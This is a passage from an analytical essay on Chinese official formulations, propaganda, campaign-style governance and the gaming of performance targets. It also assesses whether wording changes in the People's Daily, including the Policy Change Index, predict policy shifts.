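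An experiment avoids this problem by randomly selecting who sees the propaganda. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website in April 2016 and randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw no propaganda. Another read an extravagant poem to Xi by an editor at Xinhua, with a photograph of state television's declaration of position, "absolutely loyal; please inspect us". The third read a ferocious editorial against Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the party. The fourth read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had liked a widely mocked television gala.

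Together, the three messages lowered people's opinion of the country and its government and made them more interested in moving abroad. They also reduced willingness to protest by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The gala report did not significantly change opinions, but willingness to protest still fell slightly. So crude propaganda seems able to deter people from protesting even when it annoys them.

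Huang did not report whether the participants came to see the state as stronger, so they may simply have remembered that protest is dangerous. They were also mostly young, well-educated internet users, and they were describing what they would do minutes after reading a text. *Twisted tongue* (2025), a study of Chinese propaganda, also argues that heavy-handed messages have serious limits in a crisis, when dissatisfaction is growing and people expect the government to respond.

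Huang's participants were members of the public, whereas formulations are meant mainly for officials. His findings plausibly extend to officials, because they also watch what their colleagues do. An official who hears every colleague repeat the leader's phrase will probably conclude that nobody is ready to resist, even if he doesn't know whether they believe it.

### Ritual without belief

*Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, is the best-known study of public displays that nobody believes. It examines the cult of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1971 to 2000. Official rhetoric credited Assad with absurd accomplishments, such as being the country's leading pharmacist. Syrians did not believe these claims, but they behaved in public as if they did.

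Wedeen argued that the pretence itself helped keep Assad in power. It taught people what they could safely say and made them accomplices by having them take part. It also isolated people who privately disagreed, because they could not easily find one another. On this account, a claim that nobody believes may be a better test of obedience than a credible one, which people might repeat simply because they think it is true.

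There are good reasons to apply this to China. Huang's students and experimental subjects were not persuaded either, yet propaganda seemed to make them less willing to resist. Shih used the word "nauseating" in his title, which suggests that he did not consider the praise sincere. In *Study*, a news story from UC Merced, his university, Huang said that governments bother with propaganda nobody believes "just to show that they can do them".

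Unlike the Syrian claims about the ruler himself, many formulations give instructions. An official who treated the new phrase giving markets a "decisive role" as flattery would have missed a change of policy. Yin Yuan's evidence that political elites recognise small changes in wording suggests that they read the phrases for content. Most formulations are also vague rather than absurd. Compared with calling Assad a great pharmacist, repeating "integrated approach to development and security" is less humiliating and weaker proof of submission, because an official can sincerely agree with it.

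Wedeen's argument therefore fits the poem to Xi better than it fits a formulation about markets. For policy phrases, it supports the narrower conclusion that an official's repetition is not evidence of belief. The phrase may still have meaning, and the leaders who chose it may have been serious.

### The party's complaints about empty words

Party leaders want cadres to agree with them, not merely act as if they do. They use the term formalism (形式主义) for going through the motions, such as holding meetings and repeating slogans without results. Wang collected complaints about empty declarations from party and army newspapers between 2016 and 2018. Fan Zhengwei, a deputy director of the *People's Daily* commentary department, urged cadres to "oppose 'false loyalty'". Liu Maojie, of the Academy of Military Science, accused some in the armed forces of carrying out orders "at a discount". In 2023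 the party journal *Qiushi* quoted Xi as saying that learning "cannot just stop at memorizing some concepts and tifa", but cadres can easily repeat criticisms like these too.

The campaign of 2013–14, which was supposed to bring the party closer to the public, also tried to cut paperwork. According to official figures that Mittelstaedt cites, it reduced party and government documents by 15 per cent and meetings by 35 per cent. He thinks these gains came from short-term effort and left few lasting institutions.

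In August 2024 the party turned the fight against formalism into formal rules. People's Daily's *《整治形式主义为基层减负若干规定》实施以来* (2026), a review of their first two years, calls them the first party regulation on reducing the burdens of grassroots officials. Central authorities have since publicly named 27 cases in nine batches. They have also set out "six corrections" (六个纠治), which cover:

- rash decisions made for quick results
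- faked statistics
- unauthorised awards and model projects
- hidden burdens on the grassroots
- excessive documents and meetings
- formalism in inspections, research visits and exchanges between regions

Local governments have introduced days without meetings, and some have abolished assessments that scored officials out of a thousand points.

The strongest figure for progress comes from Hainan province, where a single online system now collects most statistical returns. Xinhua's *为基层减负 促实干担当* (2026), another two-year review, reports that the average township there now fills in 26 forms a month, down from 96. The system fills in about 30 per cent of the common fields automatically. Some places have also reassigned duties. In Lirang, a town in Chongqing with more than 200 fish-farming households, the township government had to monitor waste water from the ponds without any qualified staff.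 District agriculture and environment departments now share the work.

Other measures replace one kind of procedure with another. Qinghai province makes departments check each draft document against a list of possible burdens before issuing it, and has lengthened the list from 13 items to 35. In Shenyang, officials gathered to watch a film about 14 cases of formalism. The city also sent people on unannounced visits to more than 90 grassroots units and building projects, and they found 29 early signs of trouble. Inspectors in Guangxi have found 54 problems of formalism since 2025.

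A longer checklist makes more work for the provincial department that writes a document, but it may save work in every township that would have received the document. The visits and film screenings are harder to defend on these grounds, because they take up the time of the same local officials the rules were supposed to relieve. Xinhua does not report how many hours they take, so there is no way to subtract them from the hours saved in places like Hainan.

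All of this evidence comes from party media, which chose the places they described. Hainan's figure excludes requests that reach a township outside the online system, for example by telephone. Officials could also misreport their progress against formalism, as they misreport other things. In July, People's Daily's *公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026) carried a central notice criticising two cities in Fujian, Zhangzhou and Nanping, for doing too little about faked statistics. The newspaper's August review summarised the problem as assessing figures without verifying them and rewarding offenders instead of punishing them.

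The more convincing reforms stop relying on officials to report the data. In Tongxiang, a city in Zhejiang, one large company used to need more than ten staff to go through over 2,000 invoices by hand each month for a single return on its output. The province now draws the numbers directly from companies' accounting systems, much as the central government once connected air monitors directly to Beijing. This works for output or PM10, but it would be difficult to measure an official's commitment to a policy this way.

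The leadership still treats pointless formalities as an unsolved problem. Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls for deepened efforts to curb pointless formalities* (2026) reports that at a July meeting Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, asked officials to go further in curbing them and to combine this work with that year's party-wide campaign on "the correct view of performance". Participants called the work a long-term task. Excessive documents and meetings were still among the six corrections, twelve years after the party reported cutting meetings by a third. Either the number of meetings rose again, or the original cut was smaller than officials had reported.

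## How a formulation becomes a campaign, and what the campaign leaves behind

### One phrase, with and without a campaign

China's legislature adopted the formulation "constructing a new socialist countryside" (建设社会主义新农村) as a goal in 1956. It became part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform the economy in a few years, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. The party used the phrase again in the 1960s and 1970s, when it sent millions of young people from the cities to live in villages. By the 1990s leaders cared more about growth on the coast, and the phrase appeared mainly in the writings of party theorists. But in October 2005 a plenum called the goal a "great historic mission", and officials all over China soon began surveying villages, training cadres and pulling down old pigpens in its name.

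In *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, the political scientist Elizabeth Perry uses this history to argue that campaigns did not end with Mao. The wording barely changed in fifty years, while the campaign activity behind it grew, nearly stopped, and grew again.

### The steps of a campaign

Campaigns usually start with a trigger. Zhou lists disasters that ordinary administration cannot handle, crises that expose failures inside the administration, and policy changes that existing offices are badly suited to carry out. The countryside campaign followed a policy change. After years of policy that favoured the coast, Hu Jintao and his premier, Wen Jiabao, wanted industry and the cities to support the villages.

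Leaders then announce a slogan and put it in a document that assigns work. Hu and Wen both used the countryside phrase in speeches about five months before the plenum. The first central document of 2006 turned it into an "action plan" for the next five years, with goals ranging from raising production to tidying up villages.

A single ministry can give orders only in its own field, so the party often sets up a leading group (领导小组), a committee that puts several departments under one senior official. The party can do this easily because its organisation cuts across government departments. In Mao's most important campaigns, work teams and local party leaders formed such groups on the spot.

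The centre then gives each province a numerical target, which the province divides among its cities, and so on down to the township. Officials who want to be safe or to impress ask slightly more of their subordinates than their superiors asked of them, a habit that Chinese critics call "adding weight at every level" (层层加码). If the centre wants a 10 per cent cut in some problem and each of four levels raises the demand by a tenth, the township has to deliver a cut of 14.6 per cent. Some targets also carry a veto (一票否决): an official who misses one loses his chance of promotion, however well he did on everything else.

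Officials try out the policy in a few places and hold up the best results as models. For the countryside campaign, the Ministry of Agriculture ran its largest-ever survey of villages to help choose these places. The city of Guang'an picked 50 fairly prosperous villages and 60 very poor ones. According to critics Perry cites, other officials skipped the backward villages and chose wealthy ones they could easily present as successes.

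Higher authorities then send down work teams (工作队), temporary groups that carry out urgent tasks the authorities think local officials cannot or will not do alone. During the countryside campaign, the city of Xuzhou sent 3,078 work teams to its villages, with a total of 6,763 party members, or about two per team. It also sent some 10,000 other cadres to educate local party members.

Inspectors check the results and punish those who fall short. Eventually the leaders declare success or stop talking about the campaign, the work teams go home, and the departments return to their usual business.

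### When staff and money move

Campaigns start moving staff at the training stage. Between April 2006 and January 2007, every county party secretary and county head in China, more than 5,300 people, had to attend a week-long course on the countryside campaign. Work teams involve a larger movement of staff. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the province where Zhou did his fieldwork sent officials to every township in the areas around Beijing to keep order, and county governments sent officials to every village. This lasted several months. The officials came from existing offices, so their other work presumably had to wait.

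Money is harder to trace, and a large number of projects is weak evidence that the centre has committed its own funds. The countryside campaign promised more state investment in irrigation, roads and utilities, along with free schooling and new medical services. But villages also borrowed heavily to build roads and other projects, and Perry reports that some took on more than they could afford. A superior who demands a road without paying for it gets credit for a project that the village has to pay off.

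Neither Perry nor Zhou explains why so many slogans never get this far, but their accounts suggest several reasons. Until a document assigns a task to a named office, no official can be faulted for doing nothing. Campaigns also compete for the same officials, since a county has only one party secretary and he can't treat ten goals as his top priority. Launching a campaign is also risky for leaders. Zhou points out that local officials can use it to settle scores or enrich themselves, and that this danger helps push leaders back towards routine administration.

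Some phrases are also hard to turn into a target. A township cannot report that it has achieved 90 per cent of an "integrated approach to development and security". Officials can turn such a principle into a campaign only after someone has chosen something narrower to count, such as deaths, loans or polluting factories.

### Perry and Zhou on why campaigns persist

Deng Xiaoping told the party in 1978 to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns". Most scholars believed that the party then gave up campaigns, except for purposes such as birth control and emergencies. Perry argues that Deng's successors kept campaigns but used them differently.

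A Maoist mass campaign tried to stir up ordinary people, often against a class enemy, and to override local officials who stood in the way. In what Perry calls a managed campaign, grassroots officials are both the main participants and the main targets. Its leaders reject class struggle and avoid the word "campaign" (运动), preferring "activity" or "action". They also allow more local variation and borrow ideas from almost anywhere. In May 2005, for example, the State Council sent a delegation to Seoul to study the New Village Movement, which South Korea's military ruler Park Chung-hee had launched in 1970.

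The change was sometimes harsh. In Wen county, Henan, party leaders ordered thousands of officials, teachers and medical staff back to their home villages to pull up crops planted in front of houses and along roads. When poor families said they needed the food, officials threatened to cut off their welfare payments.

Zhou explains campaigns as a remedy for a bureaucracy that has stopped responding to its leaders. Officials use routine to protect themselves, hide problems and control what their superiors hear, and a campaign takes that protection away. Leaders can launch campaigns because the party claims a special understanding of history, which it believes entitles it to override its own procedures.

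Zhou's main example is from 1768, when rumours spread in southern China that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials examined the first cases and correctly judged that they had no political meaning. The Qianlong emperor suspected a rebellion and thought his officials were hiding it. Under his pressure, the officials set aside their own judgement and hunted for plotters, and he severely punished those he accused of shirking. By November it was clear that there was no plot. The emperor called off the search and blamed a few senior officials.

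Zhou and Perry agree that leaders use campaigns against bureaucratic inertia, but they disagree about where the method came from. Zhou finds the same pattern under the emperors, so he attributes it to the difficulty of governing a very large country through officials who answer only to their superiors. Perry traces the method to the party's wartime bases of the 1930s and 1940s and treats its survival as a choice. She quotes the diary of Li Peng, premier during the inflation of 1988, about a meeting where someone proposed a campaign "without announcing it as a campaign". The meeting became tense, which suggests that those present knew they were reviving something the party had renounced. Li took on the job and used price inspections and reports from the public.

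That episode also fits Zhou's theory, because inflation and panic buying are the kind of crisis he expects to trigger a campaign. His theory is hard to test, though. Every large bureaucracy is failing at something, so a historian can nearly always find a failure that came before a campaign. The theory would be more convincing if it also predicted which failures leaders leave to routine administration. Perry's account is better at explaining the form a campaign takes, such as the work teams and model villages, than at explaining when leaders will launch one.

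Zhou expects campaigns to lose force as they become more frequent, because officials learn to treat them as routine. Perry, by contrast, thinks the party's ability to adapt campaigns may help explain why it has outlasted the Soviet party.

### Work teams and the poverty campaign

Work teams began as a Soviet method. The Soviet Union sent factory workers and urban cadres to seize grain and collectivise farms, often with little preparation. *Missionaries of the Party* (Perry 2021) explains that the Chinese party trained its teams for weeks or months and added many intellectuals to them. During land reform around 1950, writers and professors went to villages to help classify families by class and redistribute property. They coached poor peasants to "speak bitterness" against their landlords in public, and some of these meetings ended in executions. In the early 1960s, teams totalling more than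 3.5 million people investigated village officials for corruption. The investigations also shifted blame for the famine away from the leaders who had caused it.

Perry thinks the teams mattered most for their effect on their own members. People who had carried out the party's work in hard conditions often came to identify with it. But Tan Qixiang, a historian who joined a land reform team, admitted soon afterwards that he had volunteered partly to "pass muster". In 2019 Perry interviewed dozens of young academics who were leading teams in poor villages, and most spoke sincerely, even passionately, about their mission. But they also had careers in state universities to think about, so some of that enthusiasm may have been another declaration of position.

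Those academics were working on targeted poverty alleviation (精准扶贫), a formulation Xi introduced in 2013 that became one of the largest campaigns since Mao. In his February 2021 victory speech, Xi said 98.99 million rural people had escaped poverty. Governments clearly backed this formulation with both money and staff. By Xi's account, they spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan in dedicated funds over eight years and sent out 255,000 work teams, with more than three million cadres in total.

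The campaign also gave higher levels new ways to control lower ones. Officials built electronic databases that tracked each poor household until it "doffed the hat of poverty". Superiors could now ask about a particular family, when before they might have seen only a county's total. Each team had a "first secretary" from outside the village, who typically stayed for several years. Inspectors also arrived without warning. In one county in Hubei, villagers held public meetings to choose which families would receive help, and the county used data analysis to decide where to send its surprise inspections.

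The county thus had several sources of information about the same household, which made a false report riskier. Local governments also monitored the teams, and some used cameras and facial recognition to catch members who sneaked home from hardship posts. Household files, long postings and repeated checks are normal parts of a bureaucracy, so in this respect the campaign built up routine administration even though it was presented as going beyond it.

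Perry does not measure whether the centre had more control after the campaign than before. Local officials still had a reason to enter good news in the databases, and they complained openly about unrealistic demands. Even if control over officials did increase, that would not prove that the gains will last. Perry cites a study predicting that villages will return to their earlier condition as soon as the teams leave. She thinks stronger local administration would work better for many goals.

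### Sending inspectors from Beijing

Pollution control offers better evidence about what happens after inspectors leave, because machines record what factories emit. A public crisis over smog triggered the campaign. In January 2013 Beijing's air was so bad that foreigners called it the "airpocalypse", and the city had several red alerts in 2015. In July 2015 the party's central body for reform approved a system of central environmental inspections. Inspection teams began with a pilot in Hebei province and had visited every mainland province by the end of 2017.

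Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, describe how an inspection worked. The environment ministry and the party's central office chose a team, and the province learned the detailed plan no more than six weeks before the team arrived. The team stayed about a month, visited firms without warning, and set up telephone hotlines and mailboxes for complaints. The local environmental bureau had to investigate and answer every complaint. Afterwards the team published its findings, and the province had to submit a plan to fix the problems.

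Local protection could be explicit. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, describe the case of Laoganma, a famous chilli sauce maker and a large taxpayer in Guiyang. To attract one of its plants, a local government had paid for the plant's pollution control and signed a contract limiting environmental enforcement there. People had complained about greasy fumes for years. Inspectors arrived in April 2017 and received 19 more complaints in three days. City and provincial officials then pressed the company until it reportedly changed its technology and moved production.

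In the first round, authorities nationwide fined some 29,000 firms a total of about 1.43 billion yuan, an average of around 49,000 yuan (7,700 dollars) each. They also detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable. Only 875 of these officials, fewer than one in twenty, ranked at or above the level of a county's top leaders. A fine of that size is minor for a large factory, so the firms probably feared a shutdown more, and the officials feared for their careers.

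Local officials also take the blame for the side effects. *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward*, a summary of the Chinese debate, notes that when local officials close polluting sites as instructed, residents are often angry with them rather than with the central government.

### Did the improvements last?

Karplus and Wu studied sulphur dioxide, a gas that coal plants emit, using frequent readings from the plants. Inspectors visited cities at different times, so the researchers could compare plants under inspection with plants elsewhere, after weighting the two groups to make them similar. Concentrations fell by 25 to 27 per cent during inspections and returned to their earlier level about two months after the inspectors left.

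The researchers considered three reasons why plants had polluted before the inspection. If managers had not known how to cut pollution, they should have learned during the inspection and kept it low. If they had only been unaware that it mattered, information alone would not have enabled them to act. But pollution fell quickly and then came back, so managers most likely knew what to do and had no reason to keep doing it. They used short-term measures and generated less electricity while the inspectors were there, then generated more than usual afterwards. One month is too short to recover the cost of new equipment, so we can learn little from this result about how plants would react to lasting pressure.

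Centrally controlled state-owned plants relapsed fastest. The centre was apparently unable or unwilling to keep up the pressure on its own companies, which undermines the usual story of a well-meaning centre struggling with selfish localities. Public complaints didn't solve the problem. People did not tend to complain about the dirtiest plants, and the plants they complained about cleaned up more during inspections but relapsed sooner.

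Shen and colleagues asked whether influential firms broke the rules more often than others, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They combined confidential government data on firms in six heavily polluting industries, with 16,870 yearly observations from 2014 to 2018. They measured influence by a firm's share of its city's industrial output, and compliance by how often automatic monitors recorded emissions above the legal limit. They compared firms within the same province and year, and controlled for industry, type of ownership and absolute size.

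From 2014 to 2016, each extra percentage point in a firm's share of its city's output went with roughly 7 per cent more violations. (The working paper's text gives 0.07 per cent, but its coefficient of 0.066 is on a nearly logarithmic scale, so it means about 7 per cent.) In 2017 and 2018 the link disappeared. The earlier link was concentrated in cities where a few firms dominated the economy, which fits the idea that local regulators had been protecting those firms. The published version, by Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), adds that influential firms had faced fewer penalties before the inspections.

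Shen and colleagues think the gap stayed closed because the centre made inspections regular. Officials who expect the inspectors to return have a reason to behave between visits. If this is right, Zhou is wrong to expect that campaigns always weaken when they become routine.

The dates make this harder to establish. Karplus and Wu report that the government announced repeat inspections only after the first round ended in December 2017, but the gap had already started to narrow in 2016, when nobody could be sure the teams would come back. That leaves 2018 as the only full year in which firms knew about the policy, and that year the central government sent teams back to check on earlier violations. The data therefore contain hardly any time between visits without inspection activity. By then every province had also been inspected, so there were no uninspected provinces for comparison.

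A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean cleaner air. If influential firms commit 100 violations a year and the others commit 60, the gap closes when the influential firms cut theirs to 60, but also when the others increase theirs to 100. So the two studies can both be right if firms of all sizes relaxed after the inspectors left, but the influential ones relaxed no more than the rest.

Studies of city air have found mixed effects from inspections. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* looked for a sudden change in pollution when inspections took place and found reductions in fine and coarse particles and carbon monoxide, but no significant change in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. It called the overall effect rather limited. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* followed cities month by month after the inspection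 teams left. PM10 and sulphur dioxide were slightly higher in the first month and then lower for several months, while nitrogen dioxide stayed higher. Weather, traffic and neighbouring cities all affect these readings, so they measure what factories did less directly than monitors inside the chimneys do.

The most durable result of a campaign may be the laws it prompts. Ding, Gao and colleagues found in *Governmental inspection and local legislation on environmental protection* that inspections led local authorities to pass more and better environmental laws. These laws stay in force after the inspections end, although local officials still have to enforce them.

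These studies suggest that central pressure can quickly change how firms and officials behave, even where local governments have protected them. The change is likely to fade unless the centre keeps checking, and it is still unclear how well the threat of another visit works by itself.

### Ceilings on accidental deaths

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so the central government also relies on targets, including some aimed directly at preventing harm. In 2004 it began giving each province yearly "death ceilings" for different categories of accident. If deaths in a category exceeded the ceiling, the officials responsible could lose their chance of promotion.

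In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths each province reported with its ceiling under the programme. In every category, the number of reports dropped sharply just above the ceiling.

Suppose a province's ceiling is 1,000 road deaths in a year. Officials can make roads safer, but whether the total is 998 or 1,003 depends largely on luck. If 40 such totals fell within 1 per cent of the ceiling, honest reporting would put roughly half of them on each side. If 36 are just below and 4 just above, somebody has probably changed the numbers.

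Real effort could explain part of this pattern. A province near its limit in November might save lives by closing dangerous mines for the rest of the year. But such measures are imprecise, so they should make reports thin out gradually near the ceiling, not break off suddenly at it. Fisman and Wang therefore treat the sudden break as a sign of manipulation.

The programme may still have made people safer. Some provinces also tied city officials' careers to safety, and reported accidental deaths fell further there. Fisman and Wang infer that incentives work better when several levels of government share them. But those city officials also had a new reason to hide deaths, so the reported figures alone cannot show exactly how much of the further decline was real.

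They also checked whether provinces well below their limit had reported extra deaths to avoid a stricter target the next year, since each year's deaths influenced the next year's ceiling. They found no evidence of this. Officials seem to have worried more about missing the current year's target than about making the next one easier.

Fisman told the American Economic Association in an interview that anyone who designs such incentives should imagine being the official who faces them, and expect that official both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure. The same problem appears in promotions. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) found that mayors who reported better results in enforcing the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted. But performance no longer predicted promotion when it was assessed with a measure that officials had not manipulated.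 The party may therefore have rewarded mayors more for reporting good results than for achieving them.

### What this means for risk-prevention targets

Road deaths are common enough for a yearly count to be informative, even if officials understate it a little, but a count of rare disasters reveals little about how well officials prevent them. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major explosion each year, and a careful official can halve it. The chance of getting through a five-year term without an explosion is 95.1 per cent if he does nothing and 97.5 per cent if he acts. His superior will almost certainly see zero explosions either way, and can't tell whether the official was careful or lucky.

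A ceiling on incidents can even make a rare disaster more likely. Engineers learn about the danger of an explosion mainly from small leaks and near misses. If a leak counts against an official, he has a reason to hide it. If he does, the plant's record improves while its managers learn less about the danger.

The centre could instead set targets for precautions, such as the number of safety inspections or emergency drills. Officials can carry these out whether or not an accident happens, and their superiors can count them. But officials can also meet the targets with brief visits and staged drills, which is the formalism the party complains about. Such targets work only if someone independent checks the quality of the precautions, for example by testing a plant's emergency valves without warning.

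What officials report also depends on what their superior wants to hear. Death ceilings gave officials a reason to underreport danger. In 1768 the emperor was sure there was a plot, and his officials gave up their sound judgement and went looking for one. Leaders who reward officials for finding hidden risks should expect some of the reported risks to be imaginary.

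## Whether changes in official wording predict changes in policy

Chinese ministries usually keep their real plans in internal channels. If wording in the *People's Daily*, which anyone can read, changed before policy did, outsiders would have a useful early warning. This is plausible, because leaders who want millions of cadres to do something new have to tell them about it. But the party also publishes a great deal of language that is not followed by a change in policy, so a good prediction method must avoid false alarms as well as catch real changes.

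### How the Policy Change Index works

The most ambitious attempt to predict policy changes from official wording is the Policy Change Index, which Chan and Zhong (2018) introduced in *Reading China*. They collected 1,910,989 articles, nearly everything the *People's Daily* printed between May 1946 and March 2019. Editors put 226,313 of these, or 11.8 per cent, on the front page.

Chan and Zhong treat a place on the front page of the People's Daily as a sign that leaders consider a subject important. The newspaper's history supports this. Deng Tuo, its editor-in-chief from 1949, lost the job after he chose not to promote some of Mao's speeches in 1957.

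Someone who read the paper every day for five years would learn which kinds of article go on the front page. If that reader's guesses suddenly became much worse, the editors' priorities would probably have changed. Chan and Zhong replaced the reader with a neural network, and for each quarter they did the following:

1. They took all the articles from the previous five years. They trained the model on 60 per cent of them, used 20 per cent to adjust its settings, and held back the last 20 per cent.
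2. They scored how well the model picked out the front-page articles in the part they had held back.
3. They scored the same model on the articles of the new quarter.
4. They took the absolute difference between the two scores, which is the index for that quarter. Then they moved everything forward by three months and started again.

The score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's front-page picks that really were on the front page. Recall is the share of real front-page articles that the model picked. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

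F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Accuracy would not work as a measure because so few articles reach the front page. A model that predicted an inside page for every article would be right 88.2 per cent of the time, but its recall and F1 would both be zero.

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on the five-year window. The next quarter has 100 front-page articles. The model picks 80 articles, and 40 of those picks are correct.

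- Precision: 40 ÷ 80 = 0.50
- Recall: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40
- F1: 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44
- Index: 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16

Because the index ignores the sign of the difference, it also rises when the model does unexpectedly well, as in the first quarter of 1993. Between 1988 and 1992 reformers and conservatives were competing for influence, so a pro-market article might appear on the front page one day and an inside page the next, and the model predicted placement poorly. In early 1993 such articles went to the front page much more consistently, and the model's score jumped.

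In early 2004 the score fell instead. The model had learned from articles from five years of market reform, and it missed many front-page articles about poverty, farmers and social security.

The index is only a number, so readers can't tell from it which policy is about to change. To find out, Chan and Zhong sampled articles that the model had misclassified and sorted them by topic themselves. Their method can date a change without anyone reading Chinese, but someone still has to read the articles to identify it.

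### What the index caught and missed

The index rose sharply before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, Deng's economic reforms of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slower reforms under Hu Jintao, which it first signalled in 2004. It did not rise sharply before the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the four-trillion-yuan stimulus in 2008. Nor did it rise sharply before or after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and the start of the three-year pause in reform that followed.

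Chan and Zhong have a reasonable explanation for each failure. Mao planned the Cultural Revolution as a covert attack on his opponents, the stimulus was a response to a financial crisis that began abroad, and the leadership did not want to discuss Tiananmen. On 4 June 1989 the *People's Daily* carried one article of just over a hundred words about the suppression. The index can therefore predict only changes that leaders have planned and want to publicise, which makes it a poor guide to how a government will respond to an emergency.

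The index's success in 1993 is also less impressive than it looks, because the party had endorsed the slogan "socialist market economy" in October 1992, several months before the index rose. Chan and Zhong date the policy change to November 1993, when a broad reform programme began, but anyone who followed the news in 1992 already knew the general direction.

The 2004 case is stronger. The index rose in the first quarter of 2004, Hu first used the slogan "socialist harmonious society" that September, and the policies followed in October 2005. In *The "Value" of Propaganda*, Chan and Zhong count this as five quarters' warning, but the dates in their original paper make it seven.

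The early predictions also benefited somewhat from hindsight. The model represents words as embeddings, the technique Yuan used to compare catchphrases, and these embeddings came from *People's Daily* text from 1946 to 2017. A model meant to simulate a reader in 1957 therefore had some information about how people would use words decades later. Chan and Zhong acknowledge the problem and explain that embeddings based only on earlier text would have been of lower quality.

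### False alarms and later forecasts

Chan and Zhong write that the index has produced no major false alarms. Checking this would require a full list of policy changes and a rule for how high the index must go to count as an alarm. They set no such rule, and their list has only 13 events between 1949 and 2015, compiled from well-known histories of the Chinese economy.

A generous definition of success makes false alarms hard to find. If a warning counts when it comes up to seven quarters before an event, as it did in 2004, then 79 of the 273 quarters between 1951 and early 2019 fall within that window for some event on the list. A spike on a random date would have a 29 per cent chance of looking like a correct prediction. Four random spikes would all look correct less than 1 per cent of the time, so the index probably measures something real. But this assumes there were only four spikes,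 and nobody can count them without a threshold for what qualifies as a spike.

The index also spiked in early 2018 and early 2019, but the list ends in November 2015, so it has no events to match these spikes. Chan and Zhong read them as a sign that Beijing was increasing state direction of the economy and would refuse American demands for structural change in the trade war. This forecast was largely right. The deal the two countries signed in January 2020 included Chinese promises on intellectual property but left state-owned firms and industrial subsidies mostly alone.

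The Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* counts this as a success. It adds another success from 2020, when the index registered an unusual emphasis on military power. A few months later, Chinese fighter jets crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese troops confronted Indian troops on the border. Zhong's own institute chose both cases after the fact. A proper test would score every forecast, including the wrong ones, against a list that somebody else had drawn up. No outside researcher appears to have done this. Chan and Zhong have published their code but cannot release the newspaper data, so anyone repeating the work needs another copy of the archive.

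They also built a second index for the 2019 Hong Kong protests. It compared the newspaper's language about the protesters with its language in the weeks before the Tiananmen crackdown, and matched each day to the date in 1989 it most resembled. On 5 August 2019, while mainland police were holding an anti-riot drill near the border, the index reached 26 May 1989. The army never moved in, and Beijing instead imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. The model could not have detected that kind of response because it was trained on a single military crackdown.

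### Counting a word in one speech

A much simpler method is to count how often a leader uses a word, as many analysts did with "security" (安全) in Xi's congress reports of 2017 and 2022. For example, Global Voices' *Explaining the 20th Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022) cited the rise from 54 uses to 91 when discussing Beijing's increasingly harsh security policies.

Apart from Wang's objection to counting within one document, counting *anquan* is a problem because the word means both "security" and "safety". Bandurski found that the 2022 total included "work safety", reliable supply chains and international safety standards, none of which has much to do with espionage or the military. A computer search can also mistake parts of two adjacent words for a different word. It can find "democracy" (民主) in 人民主体, "the people as the main body", because 人民 ("people") ends with the first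 character and 主体 ("main body") begins with the second.

The *Study Times* warned against such counts in 2012 for a more practical reason. It worried that readers would think an issue was unimportant if a document mentioned it only a few times, and that this could affect how they carried out the leadership's decisions. An official might, for example, neglect flood defences because "flood" appeared only twice.

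Even so, the crude count was right about the direction of change. Bandurski found that use of the full phrase "national security" (国家安全) rose by 60 per cent between two reports of almost the same length. The 2022 report also introduced new terms, such as "ideological security".

However, the count came too late to predict the turn towards security, because the Central Committee had endorsed the "integrated approach to development and security" two years earlier. Pei (2022) argues in *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation* that the report's focus on national security largely formalised recent initiatives and did not signal a radical shift.

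### Three phrases and what followed

Following one exact phrase for several years avoids some of these problems. Three recent examples had very different outcomes.

On 9 December 2024 the Politburo announced that monetary policy in 2025 would be "moderately loose" (适度宽松). The official description had been "prudent" (稳健) since the end of 2010. That week's annual economic conference called for timely cuts to interest rates and to the share of deposits that banks must hold in reserve. In May 2025 the central bank cut its main policy rate from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent and lowered the reserve requirement by half a percentage point.

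Policy therefore moved in the direction the new wording suggested, but the wording was a poor guide to how far it would move. In 2024, when policy was still officially "prudent", the central bank had cut the same rate by 0.3 percentage points and the reserve requirement by one point. Leaders had also used "moderately loose" in November 2008, and new bank lending roughly doubled the following year, but nothing close to that happened in 2025.

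The Policy Change Index gave no early sign of this change. *All the Chinese President's Men*, a newsletter by the index's creators, reported that the reading for the second quarter of 2024 was close to its lowest ever. That low reading was not evidence that policy would stay the same, and a spike in the next quarter would still have counted as a warning.

"Common prosperity" (共同富裕), an old party phrase about sharing wealth more evenly, became prominent in August 2021, when Xi made it the theme of a high-level economic meeting. Within weeks the e-commerce company Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan for the cause. In October the legislature authorised trials of a property tax, which would have fallen on wealthy homeowners. But in March 2022 the finance ministry said that conditions were not right to expand the trials that year, and the phrase appeared only once in the premier's work report. The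 leaders kept the formulation, which was still in Xi's report to the party congress in October 2022, but they let its most demanding policy stall as the property market weakened.

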